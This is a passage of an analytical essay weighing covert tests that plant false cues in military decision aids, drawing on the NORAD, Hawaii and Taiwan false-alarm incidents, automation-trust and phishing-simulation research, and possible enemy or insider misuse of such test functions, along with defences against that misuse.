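A faulty computer chip set off the two false alerts of June 1980, and the way NORAD tested its equipment contributed to both. NORAD continuously sent other command posts test messages to check its communication lines. These had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June, the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles, then more, and its duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines. Officers concluded within minutes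 that the warning was false, because the sensors showed no missiles and the command posts' displays did not match.

NORAD then looked for the fault by running its live system in the same configuration as on 3 June. On 6 June it reproduced the error and the false warning, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time.

During the first of these alerts, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, and it stayed in the air for several hours. Hart and Goldwater also found some confusion after officers had decided that the data were wrong. The senators wondered whether the command posts could have dealt with a real attack that arrived just after false data. A military tester would have the same worry about the minutes after withdrawing a planted cue, when the crew may still be working out which parts of its picture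 were false.

The lasting remedy was a separate test centre. Before November 1979, NORAD had recommended an isolated computer for testing, but the request had failed for lack of funds. After the alarm, officials completed the approvals in under two months instead of the usual 12 to 18. The centre began work in Colorado Springs on 29 September 1980, with no electrical connection to Cheyenne Mountain. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, put the cost at $16 million. The auditors concluded that false alerts like the one in November 1979 should not recur, because NORAD no longer tested software on the live system. NORAD also changed its line-check messages so that they no longer resembled attack warnings.

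Software engineers could move their work to another building because they only needed equivalent computers, but a test of how a crew behaves on a live watch has to be run during one.

### Taiwan, Hawaii and Washington

On 1 July 2016, a petty officer on a Taiwanese naval vessel in harbour practised launching an anti-ship missile while the ship prepared for an exercise. According to Taiwan's navy, he had set the fire-control system to combat mode instead of training mode, and his supervisor was not with him. The ship's launchers held live missiles, and one fired. It flew about 75 kilometres, homed in on a Taiwanese fishing boat and went through it without exploding, killing the captain and injuring three crew members. Prosecutors later charged three sailors with negligence.

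At NORAD, people had to work out that a warning was false. The petty officer in Taiwan knew he was in a drill but was wrong about which mode the weapon was in. Nobody stopped the missile after it left the ship. As in the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003, the barrier that failed was a mode setting. If technicians had physically disconnected the missile before the drill, choosing the wrong mode would have done no harm, but a ship on live watch has to keep its missiles ready.

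On the morning of 13 January 2018, a drill at Hawaii's emergency management agency reached the public. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting and telephone networks, investigated the incident. A night supervisor had decided to surprise the incoming day shift with an exercise. The day supervisor thought the drill was for the outgoing shift, so he was not supervising it. The night supervisor pretended to be from the US military's Pacific Command and played a recorded message over the telephone. The recording included the word "exercise", but also the sentence "This is not a drill."

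One warning officer on the day shift later said he had not heard "exercise" and believed a missile was coming. Colleagues had understood that it was a drill. He chose the live alert from a menu and had only to confirm his choice. At 8:07, phones across Hawaii displayed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile and advice to seek shelter immediately.

The agency confirmed with Pacific Command within about three minutes that there was no missile. It soon stopped the alert from going to more phones, but people who had already received it got no phone correction until 38 minutes after the alert. The agency had no cancellation message ready and had to prepare one. The colleagues who recognised the exercise could not prevent the alert, because one person could send it alone. Afterwards the agency required a second person to approve alerts, prepared a cancellation message in advance and suspended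 its drills.

The evidence is weaker for the false collision warnings near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. On 1 March 2025, several airliners approaching the airport received automatic warnings of nearby aircraft that were not there, and some pilots broke off their landings. The system that produces these warnings exchanges radio signals with other aircraft and can issue instructions to climb or descend. A mid-air collision near the airport had killed 67 people a month earlier, so nobody was likely to dismiss such a warning.

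Senator Ted Cruz told a Senate hearing later that month that the Secret Service and the Navy had caused the false warnings by testing counter-drone equipment despite the aviation regulator's objections. The Secret Service denied it. If Cruz was right, the tests interfered with a safety system belonging to people who had no part in the tests and did not know about them. Otherwise, the episode shows only how crews responded to a false warning, and we do not know which barrier failed.

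### Simulated saline in real patients

Physical training products have also been mistaken for real ones. An American company, Wallcur, sold bags of unsterile simulated saline for students to practise setting up intravenous drips. In 2014, when real saline was scarce, some clinics received the practice bags from distributors and put the contents into patients' veins. Patients developed fever, chills and headaches, and some needed hospital treatment.

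The Food and Drug Administration counted more than 40 patients who had received the fluid. One died, though it was unclear whether the fluid had contributed. Doctors noticed patients falling ill soon after infusions, and health officials traced the product. Wallcur recalled it in January 2015.

The bags carried a warning that they were for simulation, but they looked enough like the real product that a distributor and then a clinic could each miss the warning. A training bag has to resemble a real one for students to learn from it, just as a planted cue has to resemble a real error. The clinics also had no independent check like NORAD's satellites. In most cases, the patient's reaction was the first evidence that the fluid was not saline.

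### Differences from a covert test

None of these incidents was a designed covert test with a plan for withdrawal. A planted-cue programme would have safeguards that most of them lacked, such as a timer, an observer who knows what is false, and a list of actions that end the test. The Hawaii alert came from a drill whose organisers had not agreed on who was taking part, so it is a weak guide to what such a programme would do.

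NORAD's record should not reassure supporters of these tests too much either. Independent sensors exposed its errors, as did people in other command posts, whom nobody had told to treat the test data as real. But a ship may have only one radar that can detect a low-flying missile. If the tester has also planted evidence on a second display to make the cue convincing, a crew that compares its sensors will find that they agree.

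No failure rate can be calculated from these incidents either. Test data was mistaken for real data at NORAD on three known occasions between November 1979 and March 1980, but the number of tests NORAD ran in those months is unknown.

### Expected harm across 100 crews

An invented calculation can at least show which assumptions matter. The force of 100 crews that plants false cues in 2 percent of recommendations would plant about 4,160 a year. Suppose that containment fails once in 1,000 cues, so that a false cue reaches people or equipment outside the test, or stays in place after the tester has tried to remove it. Suppose also that one such failure in ten leads to a harmful act, such as an attack on a friendly aircraft or a collision during an unnecessary manoeuvre. Then:

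harmful acts per year = planted cues × chance that containment fails × chance that a failure causes harm

= 4,160 × 0.001 × 0.1 ≈ 0.42

That is one harmful act about every 2.4 years. If these acts occur independently, the force has a 34 percent chance of at least one in any given year and an 88 percent chance within five years.

The benefit would come from crews checking more carefully. The same force meets about 1,040 real errors a year, so if planting raised its catch rate by five percentage points, crews would catch 52 more of them. That is 125 additional catches for each harmful act planting causes, but many of the aid's errors would do no harm even if nobody noticed them, as when it misclassifies a trawler as a small freighter. If the harms are equally serious, planting prevents more harm than it causes only when more than 0.8 percent (one in 125) of the additional errors caught would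 otherwise have led to a harmful act.

Whether planting meets this condition depends partly on how dangerous an escaped cue is. The programme would add about four escaped cues to the 1,040 errors a year that the force already faces with no containment. If an escaped cue were no more dangerous than an ordinary error, the 52 additional catches would far outweigh those four. But a typical escaped cue could be much more dangerous, because testers would probably choose errors that matter, such as an airliner labelled hostile, while many of the aid's own errors would be trivial.

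Each row of the table changes one or two assumptions. The last column gives the share of additional caught errors that would have to be harmful for the programme to break even.

| Assumption | Harmful acts per year | Average time between them | Additional real errors caught per year | Share that would have to be harmful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original figures | 0.42 | 2.4 years | 52 | 0.8 percent |
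| Containment fails once in 10,000 cues | 0.04 | 24 years | 52 | 0.08 percent |
| Containment fails once in 100 cues | 4.2 | 3 months | 52 | 8 percent |
| Catch rate rises by only one point | 0.42 | 2.4 years | 10 | 4 percent |
| Planting in 0.1 percent of recommendations, catch rate rises by half a point | 0.02 | 48 years | 5 | 0.4 percent |
| One containment failure in 100 reaches all 100 crews | 0.83 | 1.2 years | 52 | 1.6 percent |

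The result is very sensitive to the rate of containment failures, which a force could partly measure beforehand by inserting cues while its ships were in harbour with their weapons disconnected. About 3,000 insertions without a failure would give reasonable confidence that the rate was below one in 1,000. Showing that it was below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 insertions, or more than seven years of planting at the force's normal rate. Tests in harbour would not reproduce the conditions of a busy operation, and a software update could make the results out of date.

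The five-point gain is harder to defend because the sonar experiments did not test how well people judge an aid's advice. If planting false cues did not raise the catch rate for real errors, it would not be justified as a way to prevent harm, however well the cues were contained, though it might still be useful for measuring whether crews check their aids.

The calculation also leaves out correct advice that more suspicious crews would reject. If the false-alarm rate rose from 5 to 10 percent across the force, crews would reject about 10,300 more correct recommendations a year, or about 200 for every additional error caught. Most of these rejections would only waste time. But if even one in 25,000 led to a harmful act, the programme would cause about twice as much harm as originally calculated.

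A failure that reaches every crew at once would also double the expected yearly harm, but the harm would be concentrated in rare events. With the original failure rate, and one failure in 100 spreading across the force, such an event would happen about once in 24 years. It would cause about ten harmful acts at the same time, assuming one for every ten crews reached. NORAD's test data spread in this way in 1979, when one computer system fed the same false picture to several command centres. They recognised the error because the test had not affected the data from satellites and radars. If a false track spread through a data link to 100 crews, a crew that asked its neighbours about it would be told that they saw it too.

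## Effects on crews' decisions and on their trust

A planted cue can do harm even if containment never fails. It takes a crew's time and attention away from other work. The crew may later dismiss a real threat as a test, or reject correct advice because it has come to expect false advice. It may also resent its commanders for deceiving it.

Planted cues directly take up little of a crew's time. In the invented force that plants false cues in 2 percent of recommendations, each crew meets about 42 a year. If each one takes 15 minutes, including the explanation afterwards, the crew loses ten and a half hours a year. Extra checking takes more time, about 17 hours a year for a crew that spends another 30 seconds on each of its 2,080 recommendations. Supporters of planting want this extra checking, but on a busy watch the crew has to take the 30 seconds from something else.

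### False alarms and misses in the laboratory

In principle, an aid's false alarms should reduce compliance, because they make the next alert less believable. Its misses should reduce reliance, because the crew can no longer assume that silence means nothing is there. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* points out that both terms describe observable behaviour and don't imply a particular cause. A crew that is slow to act on an alert may distrust the aid, suspect a test or simply be busy.

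In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested the idea on 32 students in four groups. Each student used a joystick to stop a ball from drifting out of position while watching a gauge that the researchers had made hard to read. When the gauge left its safe range, the student had to press a key. After practice, the students completed 80 trials of 30 seconds each, and the gauge left its safe range in half of them. Three groups had an aid that gave spoken alerts. They knew whether their aid was perfect and, if not, which kind of mistake it tended to make. After each trial, the screen showed students whether they had answered correctly.

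| Aid | Failures it flagged, out of 40 | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) of the student's answers | Average time to respond to a failure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | – | 3.03 | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 3.20 | 0.42 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 2.04 | 1.91 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 2.61 | 0.88 seconds |

Students whose aid gave false alarms did worse than students with no aid. They accepted 35 percent of the false alarms. They were also slow to respond to real failures, even though the aid flagged every one, apparently because they stopped to check the gauge first.

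False alarms reduced reliance as well. This aid never missed a failure, so the students could have ignored the gauge until the aid gave an alert. Yet when the aid was silent, they controlled the ball less accurately than students with the perfect aid, which suggests that they were still looking at the gauge. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had already seen a similar shift of attention when alerts were often false, by tracking people's eyes during simulated drone flights (*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*). Dixon and his co-authors suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people conclude the aid is generally poor, instead of distrusting only its alerts.

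Misses had a narrower effect. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its alerts as fast as students with the perfect one. In some other experiments, though, misses also slightly reduced compliance with alerts. If crews react like these students, withheld cues would damage their trust less than false labels would, although withheld cues are the most dangerous kind to plant.

The imperfect aids in this experiment were wrong in 40 percent of trials, far more often than any aid a force would keep. But even a low overall planting rate can make one kind of alert unreliable. Suppose a crew's aid correctly labels ten aircraft hostile in a year, and half of the 42 planted cues are false hostile labels. Then 21 of the 31 hostile labels the crew sees, or about two-thirds, are false, compared with 44 percent of the false-alarm-prone aid's alerts in the laboratory. At a planting rate of 0.1 percent,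 the crew would see only about one false hostile label a year along with the ten correct ones.

### Air traffic controllers and the cry-wolf effect

Psychologists call it a cry-wolf effect when false alarms make people ignore true ones or respond to them late. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for this effect in working air traffic controllers, whose software warns them when two aircraft are about to come too close. They used radar records of 497 alerts from five facilities to determine whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, how long that took and whether the aircraft did come too close.

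Of the alerts, 47 percent were false, about the same share as in the student experiment. But facilities with more false alerts did not have more unanswered or late responses to true ones, and they did not have more aircraft coming too close together. The controllers often acted before the alert sounded. They were watching the traffic themselves, so a false alert added little to what they had already judged.

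This comparison is observational, but it is better evidence about professionals than an experiment on students. With only five facilities, it could have missed a modest effect. It also cannot show how controllers would behave if false alerts became rare. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 percent of conflict alerts at en route facilities were nuisances, so these controllers may have learned long ago to judge the traffic for themselves.

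Driving research is also mixed. According to *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, some simulator studies found that false alarms made drivers less likely to heed collision warnings, while others found that drivers complied about equally at different false-alarm rates. One study found a benefit, because drivers who ignored an unreliable system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

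The difference between the students and the controllers may come from how easily they could check an alert. The students had to read an awkward gauge and do a calculation while their other hand was busy. The controllers could see both aircraft and had probably been following them for minutes. A destroyer's crew that can compare an airliner's label with its route and transponder code is closer to the controllers' situation. A Patriot crew with a minute to decide and no reply from the aircraft can check much less for itself, so false alarms would probably slow it more.

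### Justified trust

Trust in an aid is justified when it matches the aid's real error rate. In the invented force, a crew with justified trust would expect about ten errors a year. With 2 percent planting, it meets about 52, so the aid seems to make about five times as many errors as it really does. A planted label has this effect only if the crew learns that it was wrong.

Lower trust would improve some crews' decisions and worsen others'. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reports that in most studies people used alarm systems too little, and often did worse with one than the system would have done alone. Planted errors would lead such people to use their aids even less. By contrast, *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people who trusted an aid more monitored it less well. Military aids are usually reliable,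 so too much trust may be the more common problem among crews. Before planting anything, a commander could get some idea of which problem his crews have by looking at how often they already reject correct advice.

If the tester tells the crew afterwards which errors he planted, the crew can subtract those 42 from the 52 wrong recommendations and see that the aid itself made 10 errors. But he has to disclose every planted error. If he explained only the ones the crew missed, a crew that had caught 34 of the 42 would still blame the aid for those 34.

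Even full disclosure cannot restore the crew's earlier trust in the display. When a label appears, the crew does not yet know whether it is a test, so some extra doubt remains reasonable for as long as planting continues. If commanders suspend planting for a combat patrol, the crew should go back to trusting the display as much as the aid deserves, but to do so it would have to believe the people who had been deceiving it.

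People also might not make the correction. Dixon and colleagues told their students what kind of mistake to expect and gave them the right answer after every trial, yet the students with the false-alarm-prone aid kept checking the gauge when they had no need to. They may instead have been preparing for the next alert, since the aid stayed silent throughout only eight of the 80 trials. The errors were also the aid's own, so the students had no planted errors to subtract. A direct experiment would plant errors in an aid's advice and disclose them to half of the participants. It would then compare how often each half thinks the aid errs and how quickly each acts on the next true alert.

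### Simulated phishing

Simulated phishing is the best-studied case of employers deceiving their staff during real work. A phishing email pretends to come from someone trustworthy so that the recipient will give away a password or open a harmful file. Many employers send their staff harmless imitations and record who falls for them. Employees pass by rejecting something that looks legitimate, so the test is closer to planting a wrong recommendation than an airport's fake-bomb test is.

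For *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) worked with a company that sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Employees knew that the company sometimes ran tests, but not that a study was under way. The researchers randomly chose half of them to see, if they fell for an email, a web page that identified it as a test, listed the signs they had missed and offered voluntary training. The other half saw no explanation.

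The employees who could see this page did worse. They clicked on 3,593 of the emails, compared with 3,087 in the other half, and took a dangerous step, such as entering a password, 2,730 times, compared with 2,155. A questionnaire after the experiment suggested one reason. Among those who remembered the page, 43 percent agreed that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40 percent thought the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so these percentages are rough. If an observer or a weapon block has harmlessly caught a military crew's mistakes several times, the crew may likewise begin to assume that something always will.

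A larger randomised study at UC San Diego Health had a slightly better result. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent 19,789 staff one test email a month for eight months. Four groups saw different kinds of training if they clicked, and a fifth saw only an error message. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower. The choice of email made far more difference. Fewer than 2 percent of recipients fell for a message about an Outlook password, while almost 31 percent fell for one about vacation policy.

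Few people paid attention to the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24 percent of them. People who had completed an interactive lesson were about 19 percent less likely to fail a later test than those who had not, though they may have been more careful to begin with. People who had completed lessons on plain web pages showed no such benefit, and the more of these lessons they had completed, the more likely they were to fail again.

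Both studies compared people who learned that they had fallen for a test with people who did not, so they are rough experiments on disclosure. Their results were opposite, and neither measured whether disclosure restored trust in genuine email. On a ship, a tester would explain the error in person, so the crew could not cut the explanation short by closing a page after ten seconds. Everyone in both studies received test emails, so these comparisons cannot show whether testing is better than not testing.

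Lain and other co-workers later ran a smaller study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), in which 4,554 employees received three test emails over six weeks. According to Ho and colleagues' summary, training helped a little, but no more than an email warning that failing future tests would have consequences. Much of the benefit may therefore come from reminding people that false messages exist. If the same is true of crews, a commander might get most of the extra checking by announcing the programme and planting very few cues.

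### A real threat taken for a test

In *What Makes Phishing Simulation Campaigns (Un)Acceptable?*, Schwab, Nussbaum and colleagues repeat a warning from other security researchers that employees may mistake real phishing for a test. This is plausible, but it is not a measured effect. In the company that Lain and colleagues studied, reporting of suspicious emails did not slow down over the 15 months. In the last five months, staff made 918 reports of real phishing emails. By searching for similar messages, the researchers traced these to 252 campaigns totalling 28,830 emails.

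The result is encouraging for email security, but it is weak evidence about crews. An employee who mistakes a real attack for a test but still reports it has done the right thing. A ship's crew that believes a hostile label is a test, however, will not defend itself, and if the label is correct, the crew may not have time to change its mind.

Telling crews about the tests could make them more likely to dismiss a real threat as staged. If a tester explains each planted cue, the crew can better judge the aid's accuracy, but is also reminded that alarming labels are often tests. A crew that never hears about the tests has no reason to suspect one, so it blames the aid for the false cues and trusts it less than it should. A force could reduce the risk of disclosure by forbidding crews to reject a warning because it is probably a test, and requiring them to name evidence against it, such as the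 aircraft's route or transponder code.

Needless suspicion does little harm in email. Besides the test messages, staff at the company reported 7,191 messages, of which 3,531 were neither harmful nor spam. Software sorted nearly all of them, leaving about one or two a day for people to examine. A battery whose crew rejected correct missile warnings even half as often could be destroyed.

The same experiment had a flaw that would be serious in a military programme. The company put warning banners on some of the test emails but not on other suspicious messages. Employees who saw the banners clicked about two-thirds less often, but Lain and his co-authors worried that people might learn to connect the banners with training exercises. A crew could likewise come to treat an aid's most urgent warning as the sign of a test if testers triggered it much more often than real threats did.

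### Resentment and punishment

Phishing tests have caused anger when employers chose cruel subjects. In 2026, Newfoundland and Labrador's health service sent its staff a test email that thanked them for their work under pressure and invited them to request a "June Holiday". PhishingBox's *NL Health Services' phishing test shows why cybersecurity training needs trust*, an article from a company that sells phishing tests, reports that unions called the email insensitive because many employees were working short-staffed and had been refused leave. The service's interim head promised a review. In ITPro's *They risk damaging confidence*, a security specialist warned that tests about pay or leave can undermine confidence in an employer's genuine messages. The American company Tribune Publishing had earlier caused similar outrage by testing its staff with promises of bonuses of up to $10,000 after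 years of layoffs and wage cuts.

These cases became news because they were unusually bad, so they show what can happen but not how often. Schöps, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2024), in *Simulated Stress*, surveyed a manufacturer's employees immediately after an unannounced phishing test. Those who had clicked on the email said they felt more stressed than those who had reported it, and were less confident that they could deal with phishing. Most people in both groups thought the tests were a good idea, although some also described negative feelings. Only 408 of the 7,554 people who had clicked on or reported the email answered the survey, and the least confident employees may have been more likely to click in the first place.

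Whether people accept a deceptive test seems to depend a good deal on whether those who fail it are punished. Schwab and her co-authors asked 793 people to imagine reviewing a draft phishing test at work. The participants found the test less acceptable if employees who clicked would face an interview or lose their jobs, and more acceptable if employees had agreed to it beforehand. Neither punishment nor prior agreement significantly changed how likely participants thought they were to click the link deliberately, for instance as a protest. The participants were judging an imagined employer, and people may feel differently about a real one that has just deceived them.

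CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, noted that nobody had directly tested some common claims that phishing tests destroy trust. It commissioned an experiment that measured trust in the organisation, perceived fairness, stress and the sense of being watched (Blythe, Gray and colleagues, 2020, *Simulated Phishing and Employee Cybersecurity Behaviour (SPEC)*). CREST's *Phishing your staff* reports that tests followed by brief training changed people's behaviour without harming their psychological wellbeing, but that some other types of test could harm it. This was a laboratory study, so the participants' careers were not at risk.

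*Phishing your staff* also warns that fear of punishment can stop people from reporting security incidents. Losing such reports from crews would be serious, because a force learns about many of its decision aids' real errors from the people who notice them. An operator who almost acted on a false label may not report it if it could have been a test and the result could go on his record.

Crews could also come to resent the aid. Bentham's Gaze, a blog by security researchers, argues that people often transfer bad feelings about an experience to anything they associate with it. The argument was about companies whose names appear in fake emails, but it could apply here because a planted label reaches the crew through its aid. Officers who are angry with their commander may therefore trust the aid less, even if they know it made no mistake.

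Soldiers and sailors are used to drills and surprise inspections, so they may object less to being tested than office workers do to phishing tests. But they may have more reason to be upset if they fail, because a crew may learn from a planted cue that it would have shot down an airliner.

### Announced tests, feedback and practice

Supporters can answer much of this by telling crews that tests happen but not when, giving the results at once and punishing nobody for a mistake. In a study at UC San Diego Health, staff likewise knew that tests took place and were assured that the results would not affect their jobs. But everyone worked under the same rules, so the study can't show whether those rules made the tests more acceptable or useful. Houston's forensic laboratory also announces its programme and rewards analysts for spotting a test, but it has no comparison group either.

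Lain and his co-authors tested feedback more directly. They randomly assigned half of the employees to hear the result whenever they reported an email, while the other half heard back only if the email was legitimate. Employees who received confirmation that they had been right went on to report more. However, the researchers counted employees as having received confirmation only if they had reported at least one bad email, and moved the rest into the other group. Frequent reporters are more likely to have caught at least one, so this sorting may explain some of the difference. Feedback plausibly increases reporting, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

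Supporters claim that practice in disagreeing with an aid gives crews a better basis for trusting it. A crew that has often compared the aid's labels with the radar picture, and has usually found them correct, knows more about when to believe the aid than a crew that has never checked. Planted errors would give crews a reason to check, and explaining the errors soon afterward would show them which evidence mattered. Early automation experiments, in which people checked better when reliability varied, offer some support.

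The students in the gauge experiment also had plenty of practice and were told the correct answer after every trial, yet they did worse than people who had no aid. Practice may not have helped much because their aid was wrong so often and their gauge was so hard to read. Most phishing research is also inconclusive, because it measures how often people fall for false messages but seldom whether they trust genuine ones as much as they should. To support the claim, an experiment would have to show that crews exposed to planted errors reject more of the aid's real mistakes than other crews do, and act just as quickly when it is right.

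## How an enemy or an insider could misuse the test function

An outsider who took over the software that plants false cues could use it to deceive a crew, and an insider could use it to disguise a real attack. The software can already change what the crew sees, hide the change, and stop the ship's weapons from firing at the object concerned. An enemy who had studied earlier tests could also imitate them or exploit the errors that crews tend to miss.

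None of the documented deceptions described here used a covert test function. The argument that such a function would be dangerous is based on engineering reasoning and tests of similar equipment.

### False warships on ship-tracking sites

In 2020 and 2021, someone faked the movements of dozens of warships without a test function. Most large ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS) to help avoid collisions. Websites collect and publish the broadcasts. Warships don't have to broadcast, but many do in busy waters.

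In February 2021, tracking data showed nine Swedish naval vessels on manoeuvres, but the Swedish navy confirmed that the positions were false. The data analyst Bjorn Bergman found a technical pattern in these broadcasts and searched a global database for it. He found the same pattern in the tracks of nearly 100 American and European naval vessels between August 2020 and July 2021, as he reports in Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks*. He compared tracks with satellite images from the same time and confirmed false positions for 15 vessels from seven countries. One set of tracks put the British aircraft carrier *Queen Elizabeth* and five other warships about 20 miles off Ireland, where the image showed none of them.

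On 18 June 2021, AIS tracks showed the British destroyer *Defender* and the Dutch frigate *Evertsen* leaving Odessa for the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, but a live webcam showed them still at the dock. Anders Puck Nielsen, a Danish naval analyst, told Euronews (2021) that he suspected the tracks were a message to the two crews that somebody knew what they were up to. Five days later the *Defender* sailed through disputed waters off Crimea, and Russia claimed to have fired warning shots and dropped bombs in her path. A false track showing her closer to the shore that day would have been much harder to refute.

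Similar cases followed. The War Zone's *U.S. Destroyer Shows Up Right Off Crimea On Vessel Tracking Sites* reported a false track for an American destroyer that had never left port. Global Fishing Watch found that in February 2023 four tankers broadcast elaborate false tracks in the Black Sea while they were hundreds of miles away. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory quotes Todd Humphreys as saying that it was easy to invent an AIS signal for the *Defender* and broadcast it.

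It is not clear who faked the warships' positions. In the BBC's *Warship positions faked including UK aircraft carrier*, Bergman said he did not know how the data got into the databases. He thinks the source could be a simulator like the one that fed imaginary yachts from online races into public tracking sites.

These tracks fooled websites, and Global Fishing Watch did not think they directly interfered with collision avoidance at sea. A warship also has its own radar. The cases are good evidence that somebody had the skill and will to fake plausible warship movements, but weak evidence that they could have put the false tracks on a combat display, which a test function would do for them.

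### Control from outside

The closest example of an insecure test function comes from airport screening. Billy Rios and Terry McCorkle, two security researchers, bought a used baggage scanner on eBay and examined its threat image projection software. Dark Reading's *TSA Carry-On Baggage Scanners Easy To Hack* (2014) reports that they got past the login screen and found users' passwords in readable form. An intruder could have put false images on the screener's display. In the worst case Rios described, the screener would not know that a real weapon was in the bag.

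The researchers demonstrated this in a laboratory on one secondhand machine, and they had seen no evidence that airports connected their scanners to the internet. But Tom's Guide's *Airport X-Ray Scanners Are Vulnerable to Hackers* reports that Rios also found default passwords and built-in backdoors in equipment used by the Transportation Security Administration, which runs American airport screening. He said the agency may have bought its hardware without evaluating its cybersecurity, and that fixing the problems would probably cost taxpayers hundreds of millions of dollars.

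Weapon systems have had comparable weaknesses. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* describes Pentagon tests between 2012 and 2017 that found serious vulnerabilities in nearly every weapon system under development. One team took control of the operators' terminals, saw what the operators saw and could manipulate the system. Another displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue. The Pentagon has tightened its rules since 2014, so newer systems may be harder to enter. But those testers usually had a few days or weeks, while a determined enemy could spend months or years.

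An outsider who controlled a test function could add false objects, as the AIS forger did, and could also suppress alerts about real ones, which a false radio broadcast cannot do.

### A real threat marked as a test

The most dangerous misuse would exploit the safeguards around a planted cue. To contain a test, the system blocks the ship's weapons from firing at the marked track, and a headquarters that can see the mark disregards the crew's report. If an insider put that mark on a real missile, the crew could identify it correctly, decide in time to fire, and still be unable to launch.

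Insiders are also harder to keep out. GAO cites a weapon system that satisfactorily blocked unauthorised remote users but not insiders or "near-siders". Insiders have accounts, and near-siders are people without one who can physically reach the equipment, such as a visitor touring a Navy ship.

An enemy could achieve much the same effect by forging a withdrawal message, and would not need control of the test function to do it. In the invented force that plants false cues in 2 percent of recommendations, crews receive 4,160 genuine withdrawals a year, or about one per crew every nine days. A single forgery in ten years would be one message among more than 41,000, so crews would have little reason to question it. They would rely on withdrawal messages as they rely on an aid that is nearly always right, and because almost every message would be genuine, nobody would know whether crews still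 checked them.

An enemy who knew what tests looked like could time a real attack to resemble one. If testers planted cues only in quiet hours and always withdrew them within a few minutes, a crew might learn to wait before acting on a strange track. The enemy could not make a real missile match a planted one in every feature, but could choose when it arrived and from where. Bergman's work on the false warship tracks suggests that an enemy could learn the routine by comparing recordings of past tests. Each track looked convincing on its own, and the pattern emerged only when Bergman compared many of them. Recordings of tests would therefore need as much protection as the software.

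### Stolen results

An enemy who stole the test results would learn which deceptions work. Suppose the invented force divides its 4,160 planted cues equally among 20 kinds of error. Each kind then has 208 results, enough for a fairly precise catch rate. The stolen figures might show that crews nearly always notice an airliner labelled hostile but often miss a hostile drone labelled friendly. The enemy would then know which false label to try to cause.

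The pooled results are the most valuable to an enemy, as they are to a commander, because they combine results from many crews. Scores for individual crews would be less useful, because each crew would have only about two results a year for each kind of error, though an enemy might still be able to identify a crew that had stopped checking altogether.

American law already restricts the equivalent data from airport screening. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Sensitive Security Information* (2023) normally limits access to screeners' test scores, performance data from screening systems and descriptions of projected threat images to people who need to know them. A military force would presumably classify its results. But if it restricted them too tightly, it could keep test findings from the crews who need them, as the Army mistakenly did with Patriot. Trainers and engineers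 need to know which errors crews miss but rarely need the crews identified.

### How much the function adds

An enemy who can control a ship's displays does not need a test function to show the crew false cues. *Researchers find security flaws in backscatter X-ray scanners*, a press release from a team at three American universities, describes how the team altered a body scanner's software to show an "all-clear" image even when the scanner had detected contraband. Many ships can show simulated objects on real displays during exercises, so some of the danger already exists.

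A covert test function would most help someone with limited access, such as an insider who had permission to run tests but could not write his own attack software. It would let him hide the simulation mark from the crew and block weapons from engaging a single track. Ordinary training modes cannot hide the mark, because crews in a declared exercise are supposed to know what is simulated.

The test function would also help an intruder go unnoticed. In one test that GAO reviewed, a team attacked a system by rebooting it, and the operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. A crew that met a planted error every nine days might likewise assume that an intruder's false label came from the testers and not report it. This inference rests on a different kind of failure, but a programme could test it by counting how many planted labels crews report as possible intrusions.

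If no past attack has used such a function, nobody can use past attacks to estimate how much risk it adds. A force would have to compare what an attacker could do to a ship with the function and without it, and the answer would differ from ship to ship.

### Defences and their limits

The surest defence is to remove the test function before a deployment, but that ends the tests just when a commander most wants to know whether the crew is checking. Removal may also be slow. Officials told GAO that fully testing a software patch for a weapon system could take months, and some deployed systems can receive new software only at particular locations. A ship with urgent orders might have to sail with the function still installed.

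A separate test unit that the crew could unplug would be quicker to remove. But it must connect to the live displays during a test, so it cannot be as isolated as the test centre that NORAD built after its false alarms. The US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) warns in its November 2025 guidance, *Zero Trust for Operational Technology*, that isolation can create a false sense of security. An attack can still enter an isolated system through insiders, data transfer media or temporary connections, and a test unit plugged in for one watch is a temporary connection.

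Test orders could carry a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that the ship's equipment can check. Each order would name the ship, the track, the false label and the minutes when it was valid, and the equipment would reject any order that was unsigned, expired or already used. The equipment would need a trustworthy clock, which should not depend on satellite-navigation signals because ships sometimes receive manipulated ones, as Bergman told Euronews.

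A valid signature shows that the order came from someone with the key, but not that the object is harmless. The equipment could also refuse to mark an aircraft that was not answering with a civil code, though an enemy may be able to imitate the code. A stricter rule would let testers mark only synthetic targets that the test unit had created. No real missile could then carry the mark unless someone defeated the rule. But the force would have to give up false labels on real aircraft, which most closely match the error that destroyed the Tornado in 2003.

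If two people had to approve each order, a dishonest tester could not act alone. Hawaii adopted a similar rule after its false missile alert in 2018. But someone who approves hundreds of harmless orders may stop reading them, which is the same complacency the tests are meant to detect in crews. The second person should therefore belong to a different command and check the track's identity independently.

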